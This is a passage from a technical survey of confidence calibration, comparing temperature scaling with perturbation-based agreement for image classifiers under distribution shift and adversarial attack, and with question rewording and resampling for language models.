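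A temperature borrowed from another task requires no labels from the new one. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that the best temperature for a given CLIP model was nearly the same across datasets and prompt wordings, at about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another. The borrowed temperature improved calibration in every setting, though a temperature fitted on the new task's labels was still clearly better. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested 35 models and found that a temperature fitted on one set of classes lowered ECE on another. For prompt-tuned models, *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) rescales the logits using the confidence of plain CLIP as a reference.

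### Where agreement still needs labels

If the engineer reuses the changes from training, she does not have to choose how to perturb the images, but agreement may not match accuracy. To make it match, she can adjust the strength of the changes until mean agreement equals the accuracy on labelled images. With 100 labels and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the accuracy is 3 percentage points, about the same as the error in confidence from fitting a temperature on 100 labels. Choosing a strength therefore takes roughly as many labels as fitting a temperature, but it takes more computation because she has to run the network on new copies for each strength she tries.

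Neither agreement nor ordinary confidence needs labels if the goal is only to rank images from doubtful to safe. On clean images, ordinary confidence usually gives the better ranking.

She also needs labels to check that the copies don't lower accuracy. Medeiros, whose copies mostly did, advises against using copies by default and recommends testing them on held-out images first. A large loss takes few labels to detect. If averaging changes 12% of the answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the net loss of 10 points is 2.7 standard errors with 100 labels. If those figures are 2% and 1%, she needs about 1,200 labels before the loss reaches two standard errors.

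Comparing how well agreement and confidence find errors takes the most labels, because the precision of the comparison depends on the number of wrong predictions. A network that is right 95% of the time makes about 50 errors on 1,000 images, so an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. With 100 images, it makes only about five errors, and the standard error is close to 0.1. So although 100 labels can be enough to fit a usable temperature, they are too few to determine whether agreement finds errors that temperature-scaled confidence misses.

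## Changed conditions and attacked inputs

Suppose a wildlife agency fits a network's temperature on summer photographs of wolves and huskies, then keeps using the network through a foggy winter. The temperature stays the same until someone labels winter photographs and fits it again. Agreement looks attractive under this distribution shift because the agency recomputes it for every photograph.

### When a temperature goes out of date

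With two classes, the temperature that makes confidence match accuracy at a given margin is

```
T = m / ln( a / (1 − a) )
```

Here m is the margin and a is the accuracy of predictions with that margin. If the network is right on 88.1% of summer photographs with a margin of 4, the correct temperature is 2. If fog lowers the accuracy at that margin to 75%, the temperature should rise to 3.64. The old temperature would still give a confidence of 88.1%.

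The temperature can still be right after accuracy drops. If fog also shrinks the margin on these photographs from 4 to 2.2, the old temperature gives a confidence of 0.75, which matches their accuracy. Temperature scaling responds to each photograph because it computes confidence from that photograph's logits. It fails when the accuracy at a given margin changes.

In practice, confidence tends to fall more slowly than accuracy. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021) sheared CIFAR-10 images by increasing amounts until a network was close to guessing. Its predictions became less certain, but ECE still rose, with or without temperature scaling. A shift can also affect some images more than others. *DA-Cal* (2026), a paper on segmentation, calls a single temperature for all images unrealistic when the new data differ strongly from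 the old.

Agreement too depends on fixed settings that the engineer chose using old data, including the kind and strength of the perturbations and any curve that turns agreement into a probability. If the model makes the same error on every copy of a foggy photograph, agreement still misses it.

### Calibration methods under real shifts

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) made the broadest recent comparison in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested ten corrections, but not agreement, under realistic shifts such as mammograms from other scanners, tissue slides with different stains and wildlife photographs from new places.

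For single networks, the most consistent method was temperature scaling with photographs of textures added to the validation set. The textures had nothing to do with the task, and each was labelled as equally likely to belong to every class. There were about 10% as many textures as ordinary validation images. This worked at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifts, and it helped even when the task involved medical images that look nothing like textures.

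Adding the textures to the validation set raises the fitted temperature, as a two-class example shows. Suppose 100 validation images have a margin of 4 and the network is right on 88.1% of them, so the fitted temperature is 2. Now suppose the set also includes ten textures on which the network has a margin of 4, each labelled half wolf and half husky. The best confidence at that margin falls to (88.1 + 5) / 110, or 0.846, and the fitted temperature rises to 2.34. The higher temperature makes every prediction less confident, including those on familiar images.

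Roschewitz and colleagues found that, on five of eight datasets, methods that improved calibration on shifted images tended to worsen it on unshifted ones. This is probably because the right amount of extra caution depends on the size of the shift, which the engineer doesn't know in advance.

Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature for each input based on how far the model's internal features for that input are from those of known examples. It helped considerably on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on many other datasets.

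Networks fine-tuned from foundation models, which had already been trained on very large image collections, were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction was used. A comparison across model sizes suggests that the difference came from this earlier training rather than from model size. The fine-tuned networks still benefited from temperature scaling with textures.

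Averaging three networks also improved calibration under shift. Scaling each network before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted images than scaling their average, although scaling the average was often better on unshifted images. Rahaman and Thiery had recommended averaging first because an average of calibrated networks is underconfident on familiar data. On shifted images, this underconfidence offsets some of the networks' overconfidence. Adding textures to the validation set often made the averaged networks worse, presumably because averaging had already lowered their confidence.

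The same effect may have helped Hekler and colleagues on skin images from other hospitals, since they also fitted the temperature before averaging.

### Fitting a temperature on perturbed images

An engineer who expects a shift can simulate one before fitting the temperature. Tomani and colleagues add random noise to each labelled validation image, at one of ten strengths, and keep its label. They choose the strengths so that the network's accuracy falls in even steps from its usual level to that of random guessing. They then fit the temperature, or another correction, on the noisy images as usual. Each new image needs only one run through the network, because the perturbed copies are used only for fitting.

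The method was tested on image changes that were not used to fit it, such as rotation, shear and zoom on CIFAR-10, and blur, fog and compression on ImageNet. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged over networks and test changes.

| Correction | CIFAR-10, four networks | ImageNet, seven networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 11.3% |
| Temperature, ordinary images | 15.9% | 7.5% |
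| Temperature, noisy images | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Isotonic regression, ordinary images | 17.5% | 13.9% |
| Isotonic regression, noisy images | 7.7% | 4.9% |

Temperature scaling failed on some models, which the averages don't show. Fitting the temperature on noisy images raised the ECE of a VGG19 on ImageNet from 4.5% to 9.3%. For a MobileNetV2, either temperature was worse than no correction.

On unshifted ImageNet photographs, the temperature fitted on noisy images left ECE about as high as with no correction, but isotonic regression did not. Tomani and colleagues attribute the difference to flexibility. Isotonic regression fits a whole curve, so it can lower the confidences typical of noisy images while leaving those typical of clean images almost unchanged. Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for both, so its value is a compromise.

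### Choosing a temperature by consistency

*Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that also uses a single temperature, but chooses it partly by how much predictions change between versions of an image. The method separates an early layer's features into style and content. Each channel's mean and standard deviation over the image represent style, such as colour and texture. The channel's values, after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, represent content.

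In one study, researchers trained networks on three of four image types (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the fourth. They made copies of each test image in other styles and measured how much the logits varied. The networks were more overconfident on the 5% of images with the most variable logits than on the 5% with the least variable ones. Adding noise to the content gave a similar result. Instability was therefore a sign of overconfidence in these tests, although the researchers measured it by the variance of the logits rather than by agreement.

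To choose the temperature, they take pairs of labelled images from the same class and swap their styles or contents. The quantity to minimise is

```
loss = NLL + λ₁ · KL( p_T ‖ p_style ) + λ₂ · KL( p_T ‖ p_content )
```

Here p_T is the temperature-scaled prediction for the original image, and p_style and p_content are the unscaled predictions after swapping style or content. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the swaps make the network less certain, a higher temperature brings p_T closer to p_style and p_content. The fitted numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the swaps count.

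The next table gives ECE in percent, averaged over four tests, each holding out a different kind or source of image. The last column uses labels for the held-out images, which an engineer would not normally have.

| Images | Uncorrected | Ordinary temperature | Noisy validation images | Consistency | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to sketches | 9.83 | 9.06 | 9.19 | 4.31 | 3.60 |
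| Household objects | 10.47 | 9.79 | 6.04 | 4.75 | 3.05 |
| Digits | 12.55 | 11.08 | 7.32 | 6.53 | 4.74 |
| Four photograph collections | 16.93 | 14.00 | 15.13 | 12.90 | 8.69 |

The consistency method comes close to the temperature fitted on new labels in the first row, but not in the last. It can also worsen calibration when there is no shift to correct. The networks were first trained on ImageNet photographs, and when photographs were the held-out image type, their uncorrected ECE was only 1.30%. The consistency method raised it to 8.59%, and fitting on noisy images raised it to 15.70%.

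Separating style from content accounts for only part of the gain. In a simpler version, Choi, Park and colleagues compared each prediction with the prediction for another image of the same class. This achieved about 90% of the full method's improvement over ordinary temperature scaling on household objects and digits, and about 60% on pictures that ranged from photographs to sketches. Any comparison that raises the temperature therefore seems to provide much of the benefit.

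### Estimating a temperature without labels

If the engineer used the network's own predictions as labels for unlabelled photographs from the new conditions, every prediction would count as correct, and the fitted temperature would fall towards 0.

*PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by blending pairs of new images. Suppose the network labels one photograph "wolf" and another "husky". Software mixes 65% of the first with 35% of the second, pixel by pixel, and labels the blend "wolf", after the photograph with the larger share. The network's prediction for the blend counts as correct if it is also "wolf", and wrong otherwise. Ordinary temperature scaling on many such blends gives a temperature for the real photographs.

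The method relies on the assumption that wrong predictions tend to lie close to the boundary between classes. Blending images flips these predictions more easily than those far from the boundary, so the share of flips can approximate the error rate. In effect, Hu and colleagues use disagreement under a strong perturbation to choose one temperature for all images. They report that this improved calibration even for a network with only 30% accuracy.

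Like agreement, the approach misses errors with large margins, because it counts them as correct when blending doesn't change the prediction. As the mixing ratio gets closer to one half, more predictions flip and the temperature rises.

Another way is to estimate the network's accuracy on the new images and choose the temperature that makes mean confidence equal to that estimate. Clarté and colleagues did this with known accuracy. Average thresholded confidence is one method for estimating the accuracy. The engineer finds the confidence threshold at which the share of old labelled images above it equals the network's accuracy on those images. The share of new images above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Kalita and Singh found that this estimate was off by an average of 4.9 percentage points with ordinary confidence and 12.4 points with their consistency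 score.

*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) describes a related method for networks that classify items in a graph. The method reuses a single threshold from the old data and applies one correction to all new inputs, on the assumption that the shift affects them in the same way.

### Agreement across styles

No single temperature stays correct if conditions keep changing. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that update themselves on unlabelled images while in use. Many of these networks update by making their predictions more certain, which also makes them overconfident. In one run on noisy CIFAR-10 images, this tripled the calibration error from start to finish.

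Their method, SICL (Style Invariance as a Correctness Likelihood), replaces the temperature with agreement. It perturbs the network's internal features instead of the image. For each channel in the first layer's output, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the image, adds random noise to both, and rebuilds the features f:

```
μ′ = μ + δ · ε₁
σ′ = σ + δ · ε₂
f′ = σ′ · (f − μ) / σ + μ′
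```

The random numbers ε₁ and ε₂ come from a standard normal distribution, and δ measures how much the channel means vary among the images being processed. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and its value at one position is 3, two standard deviations above the mean. If the noise changes the mean to 2.3 and the standard deviation to 0.4, the value becomes 3.1, still two standard deviations above the mean. The noise changes the channel's overall level and contrast but preserves the pattern within it.

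The network processes 20 such variants through its remaining layers. The style agreement is the share of variants that receive the original class, and it serves as a provisional confidence.

High agreement is misleading if the network ignores the content of the image. SICL checks for this by adding strong noise to the content pattern while keeping the original style, and again counts how many variants keep their class. A prediction that survives this damage probably did not depend on what the image shows. The final confidence is

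```
confidence = style agreement · (1 − agreement after damaging the content)
```

If 19 of 20 style variants and 2 of 20 damaged variants keep the class "wolf", the confidence is 0.95 · 0.90, or 0.855. The second factor is the share of damaged variants that change class, so the confidence falls to 0 if they all stay "wolf". This factor can only lower the confidence, and it may penalise a network that can still recognise a wolf through heavy noise.

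Nam and colleagues tested SICL with ResNets and vision transformers and several ways of updating the network. The test images covered 15 kinds of corruption at the highest strength. Each run of the "fixed" tests used one kind of corruption, while the kind changed over time in the "changing" tests. The table gives average ECE in percent. Ordinary temperature scaling used labelled images from before the shift.

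| Test images | Temperature scaling | Dropout at test time | PseudoCal | SICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed | 21.9 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, fixed | 13.8 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| ImageNet, fixed | 17.4 | 16.7 | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10, changing | 18.3 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100, changing | 44.4 | 12.4 | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet, changing | 15.4 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 8.4 |

The gap between 44.4% and 5.5% comes almost entirely from the ResNets. For the two transformer set-ups in that row, temperature scaling had ECEs of 9.3% and 7.8%, compared with 4.5% and 4.7% for SICL. One ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 45.7% and an ECE of 51.7% after temperature scaling, so its mean confidence was about 97% if all the calibration error was overconfidence.

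Some of the detailed results look like copying errors. On ImageNet, ten of the twelve ECEs for temperature scaling are identical in the fixed and changing tests, although the accuracies differ. In the fixed tests, the transformer results for SICL and PseudoCal are also identical on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The averages are therefore only approximate, but SICL also clearly leads in the rows and architectures without these repetitions.

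SICL needs no labels to score a new image. However, Nam and colleagues tuned all the methods on images with Gaussian noise, one of the 15 test corruptions, and such tuning normally requires labels. Scoring an image takes 40 extra runs through every layer except the first. With only five variants, ECE still stayed below 10% on CIFAR-100.

### Better calibration or better ranking

SICL's lower ECE does not show that it identifies which predictions are wrong. All the networks in the test were much less accurate on corrupted images than on clean ones, so lowering every confidence would also have reduced ECE. Setting every confidence to the network's accuracy under the current corruption would have brought ECE close to zero.

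Nam and colleagues do not report how well SICL separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Their AUROC results instead measure how well it detects images that belong to none of the network's classes, where it did better than the other calibration methods. They also did not compare SICL with a temperature fitted on labelled corrupted images, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes from lowering confidence overall.

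The content check has the same ambiguity. It reduced ECE with every method of updating the network, but it can only lower confidence. It would therefore reduce ECE in overconfident networks even if it lowered confidence equally for correct and wrong predictions.

### Noise, blur and other corruptions

Kalita and Singh tested 14 CIFAR-10-trained networks on images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Across all corruptions combined, their consistency score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.828, slightly below the 0.835 of ordinary confidence.

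Results varied widely around the average. On four kinds of noise, the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. On blurred images it did worse by about 0.04, and on weather effects and digital corruptions it was about level with the margin or below it. Noise also caused the most overconfidence, with mean confidence 38 percentage points above accuracy. Across the 19 corruptions, the more overconfident the networks were, the more it helped to combine the consistency measurements with confidence.

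On noisy images, a slight blur was the most useful of the six operations. A score based on blur alone had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Random noise differs from pixel to pixel, so averaging partly cancels it out, while an animal's shape spans many pixels and mostly remains. The blur in these tests reduces independent pixel noise by about 36%.

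Suppose noise has changed the network's answer for a photograph of a husky from "husky" to "wolf". Blurring removes some of the noise, so the answer may change back. If another noisy photograph does show a wolf, and the network recognised its shape despite the noise, blurring is less likely to change the answer. The network can produce the same logits for both noisy photographs but respond differently when they are blurred. On clean images, correct and wrong predictions responded to blurring in almost the same way.

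Blurring an already blurred image does not help in the same way. The network probably makes errors because fine detail is missing, and none of the six operations can restore it.

To use this, an engineer would need to know when to trust consistency more than confidence. Kalita and Singh tried to learn this from labelled examples by fitting a model that combined both. The table shows how much adding consistency changed the AUROC on noisy images.

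| Labelled images used to fit the combination | Change in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other kinds of noise, among other corruptions | +0.067 |
| All corruptions except noise | +0.002 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |

The gain from adding consistency almost disappeared when the fitting data contained no noise. When the fitting data contained no blur but the test data did, adding consistency lowered the AUROC by 0.046. The combination's weight on consistency had been fitted to familiar corruptions and was wrong for new ones.

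An engineer who knows that her camera produces noisy pictures could still use the blur test on its own, because its score needs no fitted weights. But consistency detected changes in conditions poorly. Kalita and Singh set an alarm threshold on some corruptions, tested it on others, and averaged its accuracy on shifted data with its accuracy on unshifted data. This average was 0.72 with the consistency score, 0.76 with agreement and 0.94 with ordinary confidence.

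The no-flip certificate also became less useful on corrupted images, covering at most 0.8% of them when the threshold was set on clean images. None of the covered images flipped, but the guarantee no longer applies when new images come from a different source than those used to set the threshold.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can compute changes to an image that are too small for a person to see but make the network misclassify it. Unlike fog or sensor noise, these changes target the network itself and can give the wrong answer very high confidence. Kalita and Singh predicted that consistency would help here, then tested this on the same 14 networks. The attack could change each colour value by at most 2, 4 or 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

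The AUROC in the next table measures how well each score separates attacked images from clean ones, with low scores taken as signs of an attack.

| Score | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Agreement | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Values below 0.5 mean that the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones. Temperature scaling would hardly change this. The consistency score beat confidence in all 42 runs at every strength. It was also much better at finding errors in a mixture of clean and attacked images, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.32 for confidence at the smallest strength.

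The attack depends on a precise pattern of pixel values, which operations such as blur and compression disturb. They can undo less of a stronger attack, which may be why the consistency score falls from 0.829 to 0.726 as attack strength increases. The score also depends heavily on the choice of operation. With faint random noise alone, it was only 0.583 for the weakest attack and 0.061 for the strongest.

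Treating unusually high confidence as suspicious requires no copies. At 8 steps, this rule would reverse the ranking and give an AUROC of 0.977, better than any score in the table. But it would reach only 0.630 at 2 steps, and an attacker could avoid it by aiming for a less confident wrong answer. The best score that used perturbed copies measured how far the network's last internal features moved between the original and the copies, rather than agreement.

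These results are for an attacker who doesn't know about the consistency check. Kalita and Singh also tested an attacker who tries to make the new prediction stable under the six operations. They used four of the networks and varied how much importance the attacker gave to stability.

| Strength | Importance of stability | Predictions changed | AUROC for detecting the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | None | 98% | 0.81 |
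| 4 steps | Moderate | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4 steps | High | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8 steps | None | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8 steps | Moderate | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8 steps | High | 9% | 0.05 |

An attacker who gives stability high importance evades the check almost completely but rarely changes the prediction, so most of the images that escape detection are harmless. A moderate importance is more worrying because, at 8 steps, the attacker still changed 86% of predictions while detection fell to 0.67.

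Among the attacked images, the consistency score still separated wrong predictions from correct ones, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.87 at every setting. The AUROC for ordinary confidence never exceeded 0.50. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger attacks designed to defeat the consistency score, and they do not claim that it makes a network secure.

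## Rephrased questions and language models

To measure agreement for a language model's answer, an engineer rewords the question in several ways, much as she would crop or brighten a photograph. She asks the model every version, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and uses the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence.

Suppose she asks "Who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize?" and the model answers "Marie Curie". Software then writes five rewordings, which get these answers:

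| Rewording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which woman was the first to receive a Nobel Prize? | Marie Curie, in 1903 |
| Who was the first female Nobel laureate? | Marie Skłodowska-Curie |
| What is the name of the first woman awarded a Nobel? | It was Curie. |
| Who was the first woman to win the Nobel Peace Prize? | Bertha von Suttner |
| Which woman won a Nobel Prize before any other woman did? | Marie Curie |

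Four of the five answers name the same person, so the confidence is 0.80. The original answer is one of these four, so 0.80 is also the agreement with the original. The two numbers differ when the original answer is not in the largest group of matching answers.

The fourth rewording accidentally changes the meaning by adding the word "Peace". The model answers the reworded question correctly, but because that answer differs, confidence in the correct answer to the original question falls from 1 to 0.80. A rewording can also add a hint, as in "Which Polish-born physicist was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize?", which could make a shaky answer look stable.

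Automatic checks catch only some of these mistakes. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses software that accepts a rewording if it differs from the original and ends with a question mark, so the Peace Prize question would pass. If a rewording fails, the software retries with a stricter instruction and then falls back on fixed rewriting rules. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) describes a check on meaning that drops rewordings too similar or too dissimilar to the original, but one added word may change the similarity very little.

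Grouping is easy for multiple-choice questions, where software only has to compare letters. For free text, the software usually runs a second, smaller model to judge whether one statement follows from another, and it groups two answers together if each follows from the other. Some methods then compute the entropy of each group's share of the answers, called semantic entropy, which is 0.50 for the five answers above.

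### Rewording, resampling and two kinds of temperature

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. In repeated sampling, the engineer asks a question several times in the same words and measures agreement among the answers. This shows how widely the answers vary for one wording, whereas rewording the question shows whether the answer depends on the wording. Many methods do both at once.

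The amount of randomness depends on a setting called temperature, which divides the token logits before the softmax. Mattei and Loureiro note that people usually set it by hand to make the text more or less varied. Near 0, the model picks the most likely token every time. Repeated answers to the same wording are then identical, so agreement is 1 for every question, although rewordings can still produce different answers. Temperature scaling uses the same division, but the engineer fits the temperature on labelled examples so that confidence matches accuracy.

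If a model answers a four-option multiple-choice question with a single letter, repeated sampling at temperature T draws each letter with its softmax probability at T, as with Gumbel noise. A hundred samples would only estimate the four probabilities that the model already computed in its first run. Sampling is useful if the provider hides those probabilities. It is also useful if the model reasons before it answers, because each run may follow a different line of reasoning.

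### Comparisons on recent models

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output. They ran one of these, a 2024 rewording method called SPUQ, on the original question and four rewordings. The repeated-sampling methods used five answers to the original question. A third group of methods prompts the model for a numerical confidence rating.

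The table gives error-detection AUROC averaged over three sets of 500 free-text questions. It includes the best of nine repeated-sampling methods and the best of four prompts for stated confidence. Under that prompt, the model must give several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1.

| Model | Rewording (SPUQ) | Semantic entropy | Best repeated sampling | Stated, one run | Stated, averaged over samples |
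|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.767 | 0.769 | 0.801 | 0.765 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.792 | 0.779 | 0.789 | 0.750 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.791 | 0.754 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.769 | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.817 | 0.809 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.761 | 0.783 | 0.771 | 0.825 |

Rewording did about as well as repeated sampling. It clearly beat semantic entropy only on GPT-5-mini, mostly because of two datasets, where it scored 0.786 against 0.708 and 0.807 against 0.749. But on the same model, one prompt that asked the model to state its confidence in a single run beat rewording on all three datasets. The other three prompts that asked for a stated confidence did worse on average, with AUROCs from 0.698 to 0.746, so the wording of the request matters a lot.

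Averaging stated confidences over several samples worked better than any method that only compared answers. SteerConf had the best average, 0.826. It changes the instructions instead of the question. The model is prompted for an answer and a confidence under instructions that encourage caution or boldness, and the mean confidence is then multiplied by one factor for how stable the confidence is and another for how often the answers agree. SteerConf ranked answers well but was not always well calibrated. On one dataset, GPT-5-mini's stated confidences were so cautious under some prompts that ECE reached 44%.

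*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared rewording with resampling more directly, using the older Llama 2 models. It kept the number of answers per question at 12 and varied the number of rewordings, from one wording asked 12 times to 12 wordings asked once each. An answer to a new rewording added more information than another answer to the same one, and calibration improved as the number of rewordings rose. Raising the sampling temperature also improved calibration but reduced accuracy.

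With a model that reads images, an engineer can alter the picture, the question or both. According to *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), repeated sampling underestimates uncertainty when the model's internal representation of the picture is overconfident. If the picture and the question both change, the new wording can cause most of the variation in the answers, which hides whether the picture is ambiguous. The paper's method therefore alters only the picture and groups the answers by meaning.

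*VLM-UQBench* (2026) provides 15 families of input changes for testing such methods, seven of which alter only the image. One family hides the part of the image that the question asks about. This removes the evidence for the answer, so a good measure should show more uncertainty, whereas a slight blur should leave the right answer intact. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that writing out reasoning before answering makes models that read images overconfident.

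### The two original methods

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, had ChatGPT write all the rewordings of a question in one call. Their score avoids grouping by comparing the original answer y₀ with each new answer yᵢ:

```
confidence = Σ_i w_i · s(y_0, y_i) / Σ_i w_i
```

Here s is the similarity of two answers, and the weight w_i is the similarity of rewording i to the original question, so less similar rewordings get less weight.

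In the paper's main example, GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z would reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. It wrongly answered "No" and gave that answer a likelihood of 92%. Two of four rewordings changed the answer to "Yes", which lowered the confidence to 50%. One of the other two asked whether it was "possible" that Jay-Z would turn 60 first, which is a different question, but the model's "No" still counted as agreement.

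Across five models, SPUQ cut ECE by about 50% on average compared with earlier methods. On ChatGPT's summaries of news articles, ECE fell from 40.6% with repeated sampling to 20.9%. However, Gao and colleagues also tuned SPUQ's sampling temperature and other settings on 30 labelled examples, while for the repeated-sampling baseline they apparently tuned only the measure of similarity between answers. For GPT-4 on one dataset, the tuning raised the temperature by 0.3 or 1.3 from a base of 0.7. Higher temperatures improved calibration in their tests, so some of the 50% reduction probably comes from extra randomness rather than from rewording.

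They also tried smaller changes to the prompt, such as extra punctuation or a different general instruction ("You are a friendly assistant"). Rewording the question gave better calibration than these changes did in more than half of the cases.

In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) isolated the effect of rewording by always taking the model's most likely answer, so all variation came from the question. They reworded each multiple-choice question ten times and tried four styles of rewording, from swapping in synonyms to adding context. Replacing words and making the question longer worked best overall. The table compares the best style with the ordinary softmax confidence for Mistral-7B.

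| Questions | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Softmax | 74.2% | 25.2% | 0.503 | 0.741 |
| ARC-Challenge | Rewording | 60.2% | 13.3% | 0.509 | 0.847 |
| ARC-Easy | Softmax | 86.6% | 12.8% | 0.264 | 0.818 |
| ARC-Easy | Rewording | 75.3% | 4.5% | 0.297 | 0.931 |
| OpenBookQA | Softmax | 65.5% | 29.8% | 0.602 | 0.705 |
| OpenBookQA | Rewording | 55.2% | 10.5% | 0.592 | 0.796 |

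Rewording had the higher AUROC in all nine such comparisons, including those with two Llama-2 models, but lower accuracy in eight and a worse Brier score in seven. Accuracy fell because the most common answer across the rewordings replaced the original answer. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question. The engineer could avoid this loss of accuracy by keeping the original answer and using the rewordings only to estimate confidence in it.

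The comparison also favours rewording because Yang and colleagues picked the best of the four styles using the same test results. They also didn't fit a temperature to the softmax confidences, which would probably have lowered the ECE of those confidences without affecting accuracy.

### Rewording as a temperature

Yang and colleagues also derive a link between rewording and the softmax. With two possible answers, let m be the margin for the average rewording, and let each rewording change it by a random amount ε. The model keeps its answer if the new margin is still positive. If ε follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve with heavier tails, with scale s, then

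```
agreement = P( m + ε > 0 ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −m / s ) )
```

The right-hand side is the softmax confidence at temperature s. This is the two-class case of the Gumbel identity, because the difference between two Gumbel numbers of equal scale follows a logistic distribution.

Yang and colleagues prove the result for s = 1, where agreement equals the ordinary softmax probability p. For other scales they use a straight-line approximation, 0.5 + (p − 0.5) / s, which is accurate only for small margins. At a margin of 4 and a scale of 2, it gives 0.741, while the exact formula gives 0.881.

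At s = 1, agreement reproduces the softmax probability, which may be far too high, so the derivation does not show that agreement is calibrated. If the scale is the same for every question, agreement gives no information beyond the margin, as with noise on the logits. Yang and colleagues found that the logistic shape was roughly right for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge.

### When temperature scaling is available

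Temperature scaling can be applied to multiple-choice questions much as it is to image classifiers. An engineer takes the logits or log-probabilities of the tokens A to D and fits one temperature on labelled questions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a temperature fitted on one dataset works poorly on others. A model that answers questions about law, medicine and football may therefore need a separate temperature for each.

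Many commercial models do not return token probabilities. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for GPT-5 models. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user could get the probabilities by switching reasoning off, but not when the answer also had to follow a fixed data format. On a Google forum, J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

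Long answers cause a different problem even when the probabilities are available. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so 30 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give only 0.21. The same answer can also be worded in several ways. If "Marie Curie" has a probability of 0.5, "Curie" 0.3 and "Marie Skłodowska-Curie" 0.1, the model assigns a total probability of 0.9 to the same person, but no single wording gets more than 0.5.

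Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, fit one temperature to the token logits and measure confidence over groups of answers with the same meaning. This improved calibration and separated right answers from wrong ones better. Temperature scaling barely changes how an image classifier's inputs rank by confidence, but it can change the ranking of questions here because it alters the total probability of each meaning across its many wordings. One fitted temperature also did better than fixed temperatures and more flexible corrections.

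With access only to text, the engineer can still rescale a stated confidence. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) treats "correct" and "incorrect" as two classes, which turns a stated confidence c into

```
c_T = 1 / ( 1 + ( (1 − c) / c )^(1/T) )
```

At T = 2, temperature scaling changes a stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.75. Fitting T requires labelled answers, and scaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. A stated confidence of exactly 1 stays at 1 at every temperature, which is a serious limitation for small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The entropy of the token probabilities from a single run separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did.

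None of these studies compares agreement across rewordings with a fitted temperature on the same recent model and questions.

### The same false answer under every wording

A language model that has learned a false fact may repeat it however the question is phrased, just as an image classifier can misread every perturbed copy of a retinal scan. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) measured how often wrong answers persist when a question is reworded. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, varying the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings.

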